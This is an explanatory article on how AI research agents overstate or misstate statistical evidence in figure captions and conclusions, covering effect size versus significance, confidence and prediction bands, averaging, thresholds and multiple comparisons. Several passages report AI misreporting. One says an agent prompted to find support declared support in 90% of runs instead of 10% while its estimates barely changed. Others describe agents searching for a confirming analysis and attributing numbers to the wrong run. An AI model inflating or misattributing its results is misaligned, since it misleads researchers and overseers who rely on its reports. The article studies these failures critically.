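# How AI-generated scientific analyses misstate their own evidence

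## What a figure caption claims and what would make it true

AI systems now do much of the routine work of statistical analysis. A research agent (a language model with tools that writes and runs analysis code) can load a dataset, estimate a relationship, draw a figure, and write both the caption and the paper's conclusion. Even when the data are real and the figure is accurate, the text can claim more than the data show. A misstatement here is a sentence whose claim differs from or goes beyond what its evidence supports.

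In a hypothetical case, an agent receives records of weekly exercise hours and sleep-quality questionnaire scores for 200 adults. It draws a scatterplot of the two measures, which have a correlation of 0.20, and writes the caption "Exercise and sleep quality show a strong positive relationship." The agent made up no data and plotted the points correctly, and the relationship is positive, but it is not strong. At a correlation of 0.20, differences in exercise account for about 4% of the variance in sleep scores, and most people looking at the plot would see no clear trend.

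Agents now write nearly every part of a paper in which such a caption could appear. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiment code, saves the measurements to files, and reads those files back to draw the plots. It then writes the whole manuscript from its results and figures, while a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) compares captions with figures. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, has since built a successor that adds a map from claims to source files and a separate agent that looks for overclaiming, as Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Scientist*. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five consecutive runs that went from choosing a question to a revised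 paper with no human research input. But in the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), which asks agents for follow-up papers to recent scientific work, no agent met the quality bar that the scientists had set. It is also possible that no person has read the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let agents work for a few weeks and estimate that a full review of the output would take them months.

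### From data to conclusion

A few statistical terms are needed first. The correlation coefficient $r$ measures how closely two variables follow a straight line together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

$x_i$ is one person's hours of exercise, $y_i$ is the same person's sleep score, and a bar over a variable marks its average. The coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association. The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new samples of the same size. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of such repetitions. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no relationship in the population. Effect size is how large a difference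 or association is, and $r$ is one measure of it.

More observations can make us more certain that a correlation exists without making it stronger. A correlation of 0.20 has a p-value below 0.01 with 200 points but would not be statistically significant with 20. A writer who calls the correlation "strong" because its p-value is small has confused certainty with effect size.

The 200 records reach the reader through an estimate, a figure, a caption and a conclusion, and each step can omit or add information.

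The estimate reduces 200 pairs of numbers to one, so it doesn't show the shape of the scatter. (Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets with almost identical summary statistics and quite different shapes.) The estimate also depends on the analyst's choices, which a reader can't see from the coefficient alone. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. The published text did not explain how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in a household-income column. Without the original code, the agents had to guess at this and three similar choices, and the number of respondents in the analysis shifted by up to about 1,000 per outcome.

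The script that plots a figure sets the axis ranges and often adds a fitted line, which suggests a straight trend whether or not the points follow one. Plotting can also leave out data. Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) built *VisText*, a collection of 12,441 charts with captions. When a data table had more than 500 rows, they plotted a random sample of the rows, which they note can change how visible a trend is. They also observe that an image preserves trends and outliers but not the exact relation between a mark and its value, while a data table preserves exact values but not trends and outliers. A caption written from only the image or only the table is therefore based on incomplete information.

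A caption puts numbers into words. When it describes 0.20 as "strong" and leaves out the standard error, it adds a judgement that no earlier step contained. Readers rely on that judgement. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers took a visually prominent feature, such as a peak, as the chart's main message when the caption emphasised it.

The conclusion then drops the sample and the hedges, and may add a causal claim. Another part of the immigration study shows how weakly a conclusion can depend on the estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues distinguish a design layer (the choices of measures, samples and models that produce estimates) from a verdict layer (the rule that turns estimates into "supported" or "not supported", and the faithful reporting of its result). When they explicitly told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share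 of runs in which it declared support rose from 10% to 90%, while the distribution of its coefficients hardly changed. Among 73 human research teams that had earlier worked on the same data, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the deviance, a measure of variation, in the teams' written conclusions.

### Kinds of claim

One caption can contain several claims, some true and others false. It helps to sort them by what each has to match.

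| Kind of claim | Example for the exercise plot | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the plot | "Each point is one adult" | The data and the plotting script |
| Value | "r = 0.20" | The output of this analysis on these 200 people |
| Direction | "Sleep scores rise with exercise" | The sign of the slope, over the range that the sentence covers |
| Magnitude | "A strong relationship" | The effect size, against some standard for "strong" |
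| Certainty | "A clear relationship" | How much the estimate would vary over fresh samples, allowing for the other analyses tried |
| Cause or generalisation | "Exercise improves sleep in adults" | What happens to sleep when people change their exercise, including people who are not on the plot |

A checker with the data and the script can settle the first three rows. Judging magnitude requires a standard from outside the plot, because the 200 points don't determine what counts as "strong". Certainty depends partly on analyses that the agent ran but didn't plot. The 200 records may not contain the evidence needed to judge a claim about cause or a generalisation.

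*Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classifies errors in machine-written captions in a similar way. One example is a chart of turnout in US midterm elections, which fell gradually between 1986 and 2014. Describing turnout as "increasing overall" is a trend error. "Sharply decreasing" is a magnitude error, because the direction is right but the degree is wrong. Describing a scatterplot as showing "a strong positive relationship" is the same mistake if the relationship is positive but weaker. The scheme also covers wrong values, wrong labels, and "out-of-context" statements about things that do not appear in the chart. It has no category for overstated certainty, and an unsupported causal claim would have to be classed as out-of-context.

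Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) developed the best-known scheme for chart descriptions in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*. They asked 120 people to describe charts from a set of 50 and sorted the 2,147 sentences into four levels. Level 1 covers the chart's construction, such as its type, title and axes. Level 2 covers statistics and comparisons that a program could compute from the data, such as averages, extremes and correlations. Level 3 covers patterns as a viewer perceives them, in phrases like "an extreme drop". Level 4 brings in knowledge from outside the chart, as when a participant attributed a fall in share prices to the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They classify only Levels 3 and 4 as dependent on a perceiver.

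Their purpose was to find out which descriptions are useful to blind and sighted readers, and the levels work well for that, but they need extending to judge whether a description is true. The model classifies a sentence by its content, so "an extreme drop" belongs to Level 3 whether prices fell by 60% or by 2%. The running caption is also hard to assign to one level. "Positive relationship" is a Level 2 statement, but "strong" might abbreviate a statistic (Level 2) or describe how the cloud looks (Level 3), and a checker has to establish which before looking anything up. The levels also don't separate claims by certainty. A correlation in these 200 people is a different claim from a correlation in the population they came from, and Level 2 as defined covers only the first. Finally, Level 4 groups causes with social context and background knowledge, though a causal claim needs quite different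 evidence from a remark about context.

Sighted readers want the levels that are hardest to check. In Lundgard and Satyanarayan's evaluation, 90 sighted readers ranked Levels 3 and 4 as the most useful, and many asked for a description that told a story. The 30 blind readers preferred Levels 2 and 3, and 63% of them were emphatic that a description should leave out the author's interpretation. In 2021 Lundgard and Satyanarayan thought only humans could produce Level 4 sentences, but research agents now write them in every discussion section.

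### Misstatement and its neighbours

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond fabrication* that "fabrication", the word public discussion of bad AI-written papers tends to use, covers two failures with different remedies. They distinguish fabrication, which is reporting a value or an experiment that no run produced, from misattribution, which is reporting a value that some run did produce, but for a different experiment, metric or run. In the papers they labelled by hand, misattribution accounted for roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers. They also note that a number's absence from the agent's files does not prove it was invented, because the agent may have computed it and never saved it.

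In the exercise case, a caption that gave r = 0.45 would be a fabrication if no analysis had returned 0.45. It would be a misattribution if 0.45 were the correlation between exercise and resting heart rate, or between exercise and sleep among the 30 oldest participants. A misattribution is a misstatement because the sentence refers to one result but gives the number from another. The original caption is also a misstatement, because it calls a correlation of 0.20 "strong", but its numbers are all real and correctly attributed. Neither searching for invented numbers nor tracing each number to its source will reveal the error.

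Even when a caption is accurate, the analysis can be flawed or the drawing misleading. Suppose the 200 records were really 100 people measured twice, and the caption read "r = 0.20 across 200 measurements, treated as independent". Treating them as independent is a mistake, and any p-value that relies on it will be wrong, but the caption reports exactly what the agent did, so a competent reader can object. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same distinction for their own tool, saying that tracing a number to a recorded result shows that the number is supported, not that the experiment was sound. The drawing could mislead if the vertical axis covered only a narrow band of sleep scores, because a shallow fitted line would then look steep whatever the caption said. Some agent systems check for this separately. For example, The AI Scientist sends its plots to a vision-language model, and any plot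 the model flags as misleading goes back for repair.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent correlated exercise with twenty health outcomes and plotted only sleep, because it had the largest coefficient. The caption "r = 0.20 in this sample" is true however many other results the agent left out, and calling it a misstatement would mean calling every omission one. The agent misstates its evidence when it uses the plot to support a claim about something beyond the plot itself. Adding "p < 0.01" would already do this if readers take it as a measure of certainty, because a p-value for one test does not describe the best of twenty. The error is in the implied certainty, and nobody can detect it by comparing the caption with the figure. This kind of selection is a practical risk, since Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that subtle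 changes in a prompt's framing can push agents towards searching for the version of an analysis that confirms a hypothesis.

"Increases with" has a different problem, which is that it can be read in several ways. A chart in Lundgard and Satyanarayan's study showed COVID-19 mortality by age group, and a participant wrote that the rate "increases with age, especially around 40-49 years and upwards". The phrase is accurate in one sense, because mortality was far higher in the oldest group than in the youngest. But as another participant pointed out, the rate was identical for every group from 10 to 39. For the exercise plot, the phrase has at least three readings: the average sleep score rises along the fitted line, the score rises at every level of exercise, or a person who exercised more would sleep better. Only the first follows from a positive correlation. It seems right to judge the sentence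 by how an ordinary reader would understand it. By that standard, the participant's qualifier about the forties is necessary, because without it the sentence would misstate the direction for anyone under 40.

A caption can also be right by luck. Suppose an agent drafts "a weak positive relationship" from the hypothesis in its plan, before the analysis has finished, and the analysis happens to return a correlation of 0.20. A reported number can be right by luck too. In one paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number came from the wrong source. If the true result had also been 0.1000, the sentence would have been correct, but the number would still have come from the wrong source. A caption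 that is right by luck is not a misstatement, because the evidence supports it, but it lacks provenance, the record of which data, code and run produced a reported result. An agent that writes captions this way will write the same one when the correlation turns out to be zero.

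## How correlations, confidence bands and trends are overstated

A regression printout for the 200 adults in the exercise example would contain a correlation, a test statistic, a p-value and an interval. Only some of those numbers are relevant to whether the relationship is "strong".

### From "significant" to "strong"

Suppose the agent standardises both variables, which means rescaling each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their mean.) The slope of the fitted line then equals the correlation, so someone who exercises one standard deviation more than average has a predicted sleep score 0.20 standard deviations above average. To test whether the correlation differs from zero, the agent computes

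$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{0.20\times\sqrt{198}}{\sqrt{0.96}}\approx 2.87$$

The estimated correlation is almost three standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.33.

None of this measures how well exercise predicts sleep. Exercise accounts for 4% of the variance in sleep scores ($r^2$), and using it to predict them reduces the typical error by only about 2% ($\sqrt{1-r^2}\approx 0.98$). If sleep scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, guessing the average for everybody would typically miss by 10 points, and using the fitted line would miss by 9.8. Even if the true correlation were at the top of the interval, exercise would account for only 11% of the variance.

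Whether a correlation is statistically significant depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the correlation, because $t$ contains the square root of the sample size and $r$ does not. With 200 people, any correlation above about 0.14 is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 2,000 people, the cut-off falls to about 0.04, where exercise would explain about 0.2% of the variance.

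A correlation can end up described as "strong" through edits that each look harmless. "A statistically significant positive correlation" is shortened to "a significant positive relationship". Because "significant" means important in ordinary English, this then becomes "a strong positive relationship" in the next draft or when the abstract summarizes the caption.

A small p-value does support a claim about certainty. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a 2026 review of statistical inference, gives the maximum odds in favour of an effect over no effect for a given p-value. These are about 2.5 to 1 at p = 0.05 and about 14 to 1 at p = 0.005. The exercise result is therefore fairly good evidence of some relationship, provided the agent didn't test many relations and plot the best one. An accurate caption would be "Fairly clear evidence of a weak positive relationship".

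A correlation of 0.30 between exercise and sleep could fairly be called "strong for this field", because many psychological effects are small. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, point out that about three quarters of the studies in a large replication project had effects smaller than a correlation of 0.274. But the caption would have to include "for this field", because most readers will take "strong" alone to mean that exercise is a good predictor of how a person sleeps.

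### Two bands around one line

Most plotting scripts that fit a line also shade a region around it. The shading can represent at least two very different things. A confidence band shows the uncertainty about the line itself, that is, about the average sleep score at each level of exercise. Its edges are

$$\hat y(x)\pm t^{*}s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

A prediction band shows where an individual new observation is likely to fall, and its edges are

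$$\hat y(x)\pm t^{*}s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the height of the fitted line at exercise level $x$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the points around the line (about 0.98 in standardised units), and $t^{*}$ is the multiplier for 95% coverage (about 1.97 with 200 people).

The formulas differ only by the 1 under the square root, which represents the scatter of individuals around the average. Collecting more data shrinks every other term towards zero but doesn't change the 1. At the average level of exercise, the confidence band extends 0.14 either side of the line and the prediction band extends 1.94, about 14 times as far. On the 10-point scale, the agent can estimate the average sleep score to within 1.4 points and predict a given person's score to within about 19. With 20,000 people, the margin for the average would fall to about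 0.14 points, but the margin for an individual would still be about 19.

A narrow confidence band makes a relationship look tight, and if the script leaves out the data points, readers can't see how widely they scatter. In the exercise data, only about 30 of the 200 people would fall inside the 95% confidence band, so a caption stating that "95% of participants fall within the shaded region" would be wrong. That mistake is easy to make when writing a caption from a script that contains the number 95.

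There are other possibilities for the shading, and their widths at the centre of the exercise plot differ by a factor of almost 30:

| What the band shows | Half-width at average exercise | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.07 | The line's typical error over repeated samples |
| 95% confidence band, pointwise | 0.14 | Captures the true average at any one exercise level in 95% of samples |
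| 95% confidence band, simultaneous | 0.17 | Captures the whole true line in 95% of samples |
| One standard deviation of the points around the line | 0.98 | Contains about two thirds of individuals |
| 95% prediction band | 1.94 | Contains about 95% of new individuals |

A caption that makes a claim about a whole curve, such as "the curve never falls below zero", needs a simultaneous confidence band, which is wider than a pointwise one. A 95% pointwise band has 95% coverage at each value of $x$ separately. For a straight line fitted to 200 points, the entire true line stays inside the pointwise band in only about 85% of samples.

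The shaded band on a plot is usually the plotting software's default. In Python, seaborn's line plots and regression plots shade a 95% confidence interval unless the script specifies something else. In R, ggplot2's smoothing layer shades a pointwise 95% confidence band by default. Neither draws a prediction band by default. Matplotlib, the library seaborn is built on, has a general function that shades the space between any two curves the script supplies, so the only reliable way to tell what that band represents is to read the code that computed the curves.

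Human authors have never settled on a convention for error bars either. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles that *Nature Methods* published in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and 5% were unexplained. Only one showed a 95% confidence interval. A model trained on such papers can't infer from custom what a band means, and readers have to guess if the caption doesn't tell them.

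### What readers make of the bands

Hofman and colleagues tested what happens when people see the uncertainty in an average but need to know how much individual outcomes vary. Participants in their first experiment imagined sliding boulders across ice against an equally skilled opponent, with 250 "Ice Dollars" for the winner. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied a lot (the standard deviation was 15.3 metres), so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Half the participants saw a plot of the two averages with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. The other half saw the same averages with 95% prediction intervals.

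The researchers analysed the answers of the 1,743 people who passed an attention check. On average, people who saw confidence intervals gave the special boulder an 86% chance of winning. Those who saw prediction intervals gave it 67%, which is much closer to the true chance but still too high. The first group would pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder and the second group 50. A buyer maximising expected winnings would pay 17.5.

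Some participants read a caption that covered both kinds of interval, whichever one the plot displayed. The gap in willingness to pay narrowed but remained, at 72 Ice Dollars for the confidence-interval plot and 54 for the other, so a complete and accurate caption only partly corrected the impression the plot gave.

The second experiment, with 1,830 people after exclusions, added two displays. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the vertical axis to cover the full range of individual slides. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide from each boulder. For the small effect, participants were willing to pay an average of 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. Participants also drew the distribution of slides they expected for each boulder. They placed the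 averages about right in every condition, but those who had seen confidence intervals mistook the precision of the average for consistency between slides and drew distributions with a standard deviation of around 11 metres instead of 15.3.

Confidence intervals also made people worse at telling a small effect from a large one. Half the participants in the second experiment saw a boulder that won 76% of the time instead of 57%. The average estimate was 10 percentage points higher for the large effect among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation, but only 3 points higher among people who saw confidence intervals. Many answers in the confidence interval group were already close to 100% for the small effect.

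These participants were laypeople, and Hofman and colleagues left open whether scientists would do better. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023), Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomised experiments that showed participants the same findings with different kinds of uncertainty displayed. They report sizable misperceptions and conclude that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes.

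The design of the display also has smaller effects. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four ways of drawing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. They were concerned that emphasizing averages leads viewers to judge an effect by the visual distance between two marks and overlook the spread. Adding the mark slightly biased people's estimates of effect size and their decisions, though this influence is minor next to the gap between 86% and 67%.

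A confidence band is the right display for a claim about an average. A health department that wants to know how much average sleep would change across a city should therefore be shown one. All of Hofman and colleagues' questions concerned a single slide, and for a single outcome the prediction interval is the right display. However, prediction intervals can stretch the axis until a real difference in averages becomes hard to see. A sensible way to test a caption is to check whether its claim concerns averages or individuals, and whether the plot shows the matching band. Most readers will take "People who exercise more sleep better" as a claim about individuals.

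### Averaging before plotting

A scatterplot of 200 points with a correlation of 0.20 looks like a shapeless cloud, so an agent may try to make it easier to read. A common method is to sort people by exercise, divide them into ten groups of 20 and plot each group's average. The ten points line up much better than the 200 did. The expected correlation between group averages is approximately

$$r_{\text{groups}}\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/m}}$$

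where $m$ is the number of people per group. With $r=0.20$ and $m=20$ this comes to about 0.67. Averaging has cancelled most of the variation between individuals and left the small systematic part almost intact. With 2,000 people in ten groups of 200, the same underlying correlation of 0.20 would produce a correlation of about 0.94 between the averages, and the plot would look like a law of physics.

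The grouped plot correctly shows how average sleep changes with exercise, because the slope of its line is still about 0.20. But a caption misstates the evidence when it applies the grouped correlation to individual people, as in "exercise and sleep quality were strongly correlated (r = 0.67)". A checker can catch this mistake only by noticing that each plotted point is a group, because 0.67 is the correct correlation of the ten points and will match the agent's output.

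Grouping the individuals increases the correlation but makes the result less statistically significant. Ten points with a correlation of 0.67 give a p-value of about 0.03, against 0.005 for the 200 individuals. An agent that reported the grouped correlation with the individual-level p-value would make the evidence look stronger than it does in either analysis, even though both numbers are genuine.

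### When one result is significant and another is not

Agents often break a result down by subgroup. Suppose that half of the 200 adults are women and half are men, and that the correlation between exercise and sleep quality is 0.27 in women (p = 0.007) and 0.13 in men (p = 0.20). A caption might read "Exercise predicts sleep quality in women but not in men." The agent would have to test the difference between the two correlations to support that claim. The p-value for that difference is about 0.31, so the data are compatible with the same relationship in both sexes.

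The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern drew attention to this mistake in 2006. In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.01) and the second is 1 standard error from zero (p = 0.32), so one is significant and the other is nowhere near. For independent estimates, the standard error of the difference is

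$$\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx 14.1$$

The estimates differ by 15, barely more than one standard error (p = 0.29). McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* that people who sort results into "significant" and "nonsignificant" go on to see a conflict between results in different categories. P-values vary so much from sample to sample that two studies of the same effect will often fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

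Whether error bars overlap is an unreliable test of whether a difference is significant. If two independent 95% confidence intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, and the intervals can overlap somewhat while the difference is still significant. If the bars show one standard error and just touch, the p-value is about 0.16. A caption writer who doesn't know which bars the script drew could wrongly call a difference significant or wrongly dismiss it.

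### Trends over time

Suppose an agent also has one clinic's average sleep score for each of 60 months and writes, "Sleep quality has improved steadily." Analyses of time series can contain all the errors above and a few that are specific to time series.

Smoothing can make a trend look stronger than it is. A five-month moving average replaces each month's value with the average of five neighbouring months, which removes most of the month-to-month noise. If time accounted for 4% of the variance in the raw series and the noise in different months was independent, it would account for about 17% after smoothing, though the slope would stay about the same. Grouping points in a scatterplot and plotting their averages has the same effect. The smoothed line also rises and falls in waves that the raw data may not contain, because neighbouring points share four of their five months. If an analysis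 says that a measure rose "steadily", the steadiness may come from the smoothing rather than from the underlying data.

The choice of endpoints can make noise look like a trend. In 60 months of pure noise, the highest value will on average be about 4.6 standard deviations above the lowest. If the lowest comes first, the sentence "scores rose from a low of 61 in March 2022 to a high of 79 in August 2024" can be true of a series with no trend. Comparing the first month with the last is less misleading, because the writer didn't pick those months for their values, but it uses only two of the 60 points. A fitted slope uses all of them, although it also depends on where the data begin and end.

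Autocorrelation, which means that each month's value resembles the value before it, causes the least visible problem. The clinic's patients in June are mostly the same people as in May, so a good month tends to follow a good month. Standard formulas treat 60 months as 60 separate pieces of evidence. If the correlation between successive months is $\rho$ and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the effective number of independent observations is roughly

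$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}=60\times\frac{0.4}{1.6}=15$$

for a lag-one correlation of 0.6. With a quarter of the information, the true standard error is about twice what the ordinary formula gives. A slope with a reported $t$ of 3 and a p-value of 0.004 would really have a $t$ of about 1.5, which is unremarkable. An agent that ignored autocorrelation in series like this would find a "significant" trend in roughly three out of ten cases where none existed, instead of one in twenty. The confidence band around the trend line would be too narrow by the same factor of two. A caption that relies on the uncorrected p-value to announce "a clear upward trend" will claim more than the 60 months support.

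### Language models and the 0.05 threshold

Language models learn statistics from human writing, and people who work with statistics often misinterpret them. McShane and colleagues describe an earlier study in which psychology students and lecturers judged six false statements about a result with p = 0.01. All 44 students failed to reject at least one, as did most of the lecturers, including 24 of the 30 who taught statistics. McShane told Kellogg Insight, in *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human*, that he and his colleagues guessed models would repeat common human mistakes.

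One study tested AI models for "dichotomania", the habit of treating results just below p = 0.05 as real and results just above it as showing no effect. One question described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, then asked whether a new patient was more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on A, or whether this could not be determined. The researchers varied only the p-value and put each version to 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 100 times, in August and September 2024. They counted "more likely on A" as correct at every p-value. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051.

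For most of the models, that tenth of a percentage point changed everything. The results in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* include these counts of correct answers out of 100:

| Model | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.051, with advice on p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 | 31 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 | 99 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 |
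| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | 93 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the trials in the last column, the prompt included six principles from the American Statistical Association, one of which warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Surprisingly, this advice made several models worse. McShane and colleagues suggest that mentioning p-values and thresholds may have led the models to give them more weight, though this is a guess. Given this result, adding a paragraph of statistical guidance to the prompt may not fix captions and could make them worse.

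"Cannot be determined" is arguably a defensible answer to a question about a future patient, and a cautious reader might give it at both p = 0.049 and p = 0.051. But switching answers between those two values is hard to defend. A fixed threshold makes sense for a yes-or-no decision under a rule set in advance, but the task here was to give the most accurate statement.

The same error appeared on a simpler question in the study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the best summary of results in which cancer patients in one group lived 8.2 months on average and those in another lived 7.5. It chose the correct answer, that the first group lived longer, in all 100 trials when the p-value was 0.049 but in none when it was 0.051. It answered correctly every time when each option began with a phrase limiting it to the subjects in the study.

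Relying on a p-value threshold of 0.05 produces understatement as well as overstatement. If the agent had found the same correlation of 0.20 in 96 people, the p-value would have been 0.051, and with 97 people it would have been just under 0.05. An agent that relied only on this threshold would report no relationship in the first case and a significant one in the second because of one extra questionnaire.

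All of these models are now two years old. McShane and colleagues also tried o3-mini, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers, and found the same jump at 0.05 on the drug questions. Other work suggests that models may recognise an error when asked about it directly and still make it in their own writing. *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* gave 25 false statements about statistical tests to six language-model configurations. They rejected most of the statements, and some made no errors when given them one at a time. But writing a caption is much more like explaining a statement than judging it true or false, and the models' explanations often added new mistakes, including overconfident readings of intervals and a ritual reliance on thresholds.

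A similar gap appears when a model reads uncertainty from a picture. In *Do Large Language Models Reason About Uncertainty Like Humans?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use hurricane forecasts to rate the likely damage to an oil platform from 1 to 7. Many of the forecasts used a cone that widens as the storm's path becomes less certain. On a questionnaire, the model recognised that the cone's width represents uncertainty, not the storm's intensity. Yet when it rated each forecast in a new conversation, it rated damage to platforms at the centre of the cone about 0.6 points higher at 48 hours than at 24. Human participants also tend to give higher ratings at 48 hours. When the forecast showed a bundle of possible tracks instead of a cone, the model's ratings fell with time.

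### Tests of newer agents

Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models on whole analyses. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). The researchers ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled, so that no relationships remained. They also varied details that should not affect a competent analyst, such as the column names or a hint about the expected answer.

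They report that a "yes" was not well supported in 6 of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was below 50, so it leaned towards "no" and was probably right to, which means that 6 in 11 is not a rate of overclaiming. In the sixth, the agent leaned towards "yes", with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with its answers to pure noise. Its scores on that dataset varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 19.9, that a user who ran the analysis once could have received a confident answer in either direction. The confidence that agents reported was also a poor guide to how stable their conclusions were.

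The agent did respond to the strength of a relationship. When Rewolinski and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the explanatory variables accounted for none, 1% or 10% of the variance in the outcome, its answers generally became more positive as the share rose. The exercise example, at 4%, is within that range. But they also observed agents overinterpreting estimates that were not statistically significant. The 2024 models made the opposite error, reporting no effect whenever the p-value was above 0.05.

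*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents get the p-value right. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks based on published research and teaching materials. In each task, the agent has to choose a statistical test, run it and decide whether the result is significant at 0.05. In one example, an agent based on GPT-5.4 looked for an association between the number of mutations in a tumour and the tumour's purity. The agent identified a few outliers but fitted a straight line anyway, and those points made the relationship highly significant. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant association.

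GPT-5.4 reached the correct verdict in 92.9% of attempts on the easier tasks and 58.3% on the harder ones, which include outliers, clustered observations and methods that require careful checks of their assumptions. Miao and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required the p-value to be roughly right; for a true value of 0.005, anything between about 0.001 and 0.02 would pass. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 64.7% of attempts on the easier tasks and 30.5% on the harder ones. An agent that gets the verdict right with the wrong p-value will misstate the certainty of its result even if its caption copies that p-value exactly.

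McShane and colleagues doubted that larger models and more human feedback would improve the interpretation of statistics. A more targeted method shows some promise. Miao and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of synthetic problems, rewarding it mainly for accurate p-values, and its share of correct verdicts on the harder tasks rose from 37.5% to 63.4%. But part of the reward depended on whether the p-value was on the correct side of 0.05, which could reinforce the habit that McShane and colleagues criticise. Neither 2026 study repeats the comparison of 0.049 with 0.051. P-Bench also does not test the practical significance of effects, so an agent could pass all 425 tasks and still describe a correlation of 0.20 as strong.

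## How choosing among many analyses inflates the plotted result

The calculations so far assume that the exercise plot was the only analysis the agent ran. The plot's p-value is misleading if, as in the earlier case, the agent tried 20 health outcomes and plotted sleep quality because it had the largest coefficient.

### The largest of 20 correlations

Suppose that exercise is unrelated to all 20 outcomes and that the outcomes are unrelated to each other. Each test has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one of them does is

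$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

With 200 people, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so most such correlations come out close to zero. But the largest of the 20, ignoring its sign, is typically about 0.15. On its own it would have a p-value of 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.28. Both numbers grow as the agent tries more outcomes:

| Unrelated outcomes tried | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 | Typical size of the largest correlation (n = 200) |
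|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.24 |

The p-value of 0.005 for the exercise result is correct for a single planned test. If sleep was the best of 20 outcomes, the relevant figure is the probability that the largest of 20 null correlations would be at least that far from zero, which is about 0.09 if the outcomes are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, gives nearly the same answer. Health outcomes overlap (for example, people who sleep badly also tend to report low mood), so the 20 tests act like a smaller number of independent ones, and the right figure is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.09. Adding "the largest of 20 correlations tested" to the caption could let readers judge this for themselves.

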